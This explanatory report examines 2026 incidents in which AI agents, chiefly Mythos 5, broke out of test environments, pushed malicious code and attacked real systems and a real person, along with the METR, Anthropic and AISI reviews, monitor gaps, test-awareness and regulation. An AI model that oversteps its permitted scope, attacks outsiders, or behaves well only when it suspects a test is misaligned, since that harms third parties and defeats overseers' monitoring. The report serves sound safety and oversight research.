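Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run's transcript separately, and the copies classed 79% as signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence as real in only 1% of cases, treated it as part of the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in the rest. The internal research model dismissed less of the evidence, classing 31% as real during the run, while a separate copy classed 66% that way.

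Some discounting is reasonable, because the prompt had ruled out internet access. Suppose a model starts out 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, and each new piece of evidence is twice as likely if the internet is real. If the pieces are independent, then after ten of them the odds that it is real are

(1 / 999) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 1.03

or about even. After 20 pieces, they are about 1,000 to 1. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a confident starting point can't excuse ignoring the evidence for hundreds of steps.

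Mythos 5, by contrast, became less likely to acknowledge that its actions could affect real systems. When Anthropic paused the transcript shortly after the model had decided to publish the package and asked about this, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it did so in almost none.

When Anthropic replayed the moment of decision with clearer signs of a real system, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. Similarly, the software in Waymo's car detected the water on the flooded road, but the car drove on.

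A direct statement worked better. When Anthropic inserted a line saying the system was a live host on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a rule stated once at the start might have had little effect by the end.

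Opus 4.7 had recognized that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. Additional proof that the company was real did not change how often the model engaged with its site. A notice prohibiting access cut that rate from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

AISI's researchers found the same problem in their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack with up to 16 added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. As they added more facts, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that attacking would harm someone, but it attacked in every replay they observed. When they also added a section to its working notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

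A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic tested a new monitor of this kind on the incidents, and it would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behavior reliably in its tests. Its public cyber filters would have blocked the three incidents that the company studied in depth.

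### The three reviews

METR, Anthropic and AISI all investigated, but with very different access.

| Reviewer | What it could examine | What it did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| METR, on OpenAI's incident | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, an archive of their messages, and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers | Training, safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and remedies |
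| Anthropic, on its own incidents and AISI's | The transcripts, its training data and the models' internal activity | The fourth incident in the same depth as the others |
| AISI, on its own incident | Unredacted transcripts and the full reasoning of every model it tested | How the companies had trained the models |

METR's review was the only one by an organization that had neither run the test nor built the model. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, June 26 to July 13, and could remove any non-public information from their report.

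Wijk and colleagues stated that they knew of no important redactions beyond those they had marked. They stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that they had worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future, and that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

The investigators could not run the research model that had led the attack, and they had far too much material to read themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the material, although copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

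The reviewers had some influence over their access. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. After they noted in draft reports that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided a set of 1,196. The reviewers checked this set and found that it covered the vast majority of the relevant activity.

Anthropic had the deepest access and the most obvious conflict of interest. Its September assessment is harsher than its July one, which counts in the company's favor, but outsiders can't check most of what it wrote about training. Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR wide access for at least eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also trace misbehavior to its causes in training, and could take weeks or months.

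According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. AISI was investigating its own test of Anthropic's model, but it worked closely with Anthropic, and the two published their findings on the same day, October 23. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two separate inquiries would have provided.

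All three reviewers concluded that the agents were trying to complete or cheat on their assigned tasks, not pursuing an unrelated aim. Mythos 5 justified its attacks by writing that its targets were simulated, so clearer labels on real systems might have helped at Anthropic. Such labels might have done little at OpenAI, where the agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined the attack anyway.

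Before the agents crossed the boundary, they had often run out of permitted ways to succeed because the task was impossible or the target had disappeared. Testers can detect that condition early and give the agent a way to end the task, much as an automated car needs a minimal risk condition. Anthropic replayed its research model's run with a working command for ending a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model used the command within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

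### When a model suspects a test

AISI built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them to see how common the behavior was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and Anthropic's newer Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in 1% or less.

Better training may explain such improvements. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that adding to training more exercises on alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI could not determine how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from better recognition of tests.

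A test can overstate the danger if the model concludes that its targets are simulated and attacks more readily than it would in real use. It can also understate the danger, because a model that concludes someone is testing its conduct may behave better than usual. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret.

In a sandbox (a sealed test environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. However, Help Net Security reported that month that it voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledged makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*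 (2026) reports that in separate tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation 96% of the time.

These figures come from different tests, but combining them shows that an overall breakout rate of 3.1% is compatible with very different rates in runs where the model does not suspect a test. In 1,000 runs, a model that matched both figures would suspect a test in 960 and break out in 31. If suspicion had no effect on its behavior, it would break out in about 3% of the other 40 runs. If it broke out only when it suspected nothing, all 31 breakouts would be among those 40 runs, a rate of 78%.

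Testers can't easily create a situation that a model treats as real, in the way that an engineer can wet a road to test how a car brakes in the rain. This is a problem for the whole idea of tested conditions. If a model behaves differently when it identifies a situation as a possible test, and it identifies nearly every test that way, then ordinary use is largely outside the tested conditions, even when the tasks and tools are the same.

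Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize the laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers helped expose this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Nobody has shown that Anthropic designed its model to behave differently in tests, but AI companies can partly adopt the same remedy by examining records of real use. They can also check whether models still suspect they are being tested, since some write that they are in a simulation even during real use. Companies still need isolation that works however the model behaves, because they can't let it attack real systems to find out what it would do.

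Bad behavior in a test is also more informative than good behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behavior seriously even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated when it was in fact attacking a real person.

### California's suit and the White House accord

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", acknowledging that it was serious without admitting that the company broke the law.

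The administrator access in June and the outage in July are relevant to whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. OpenAI has also said that agents were using unauthorized message boards in training as early as May. OpenAI could cite the pause and the repairs before the restart in its defense. METR agreed not to examine whether those measures were adequate, so a court would need other evidence.

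The federal response so far relies on companies' promises. On September 29, 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On December 3, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

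The suit concerns duties that California says the law already imposes, and a court could enforce them if the state wins. A company that missed the accord's deadline would only be breaking a promise, although the government could embarrass it for that. Under the timetable, companies are also due to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are ready. An auditor hired in December may therefore have to negotiate its own terms, as METR had to at OpenAI, including which transcripts it may read and what the company may remove from the auditor's report.
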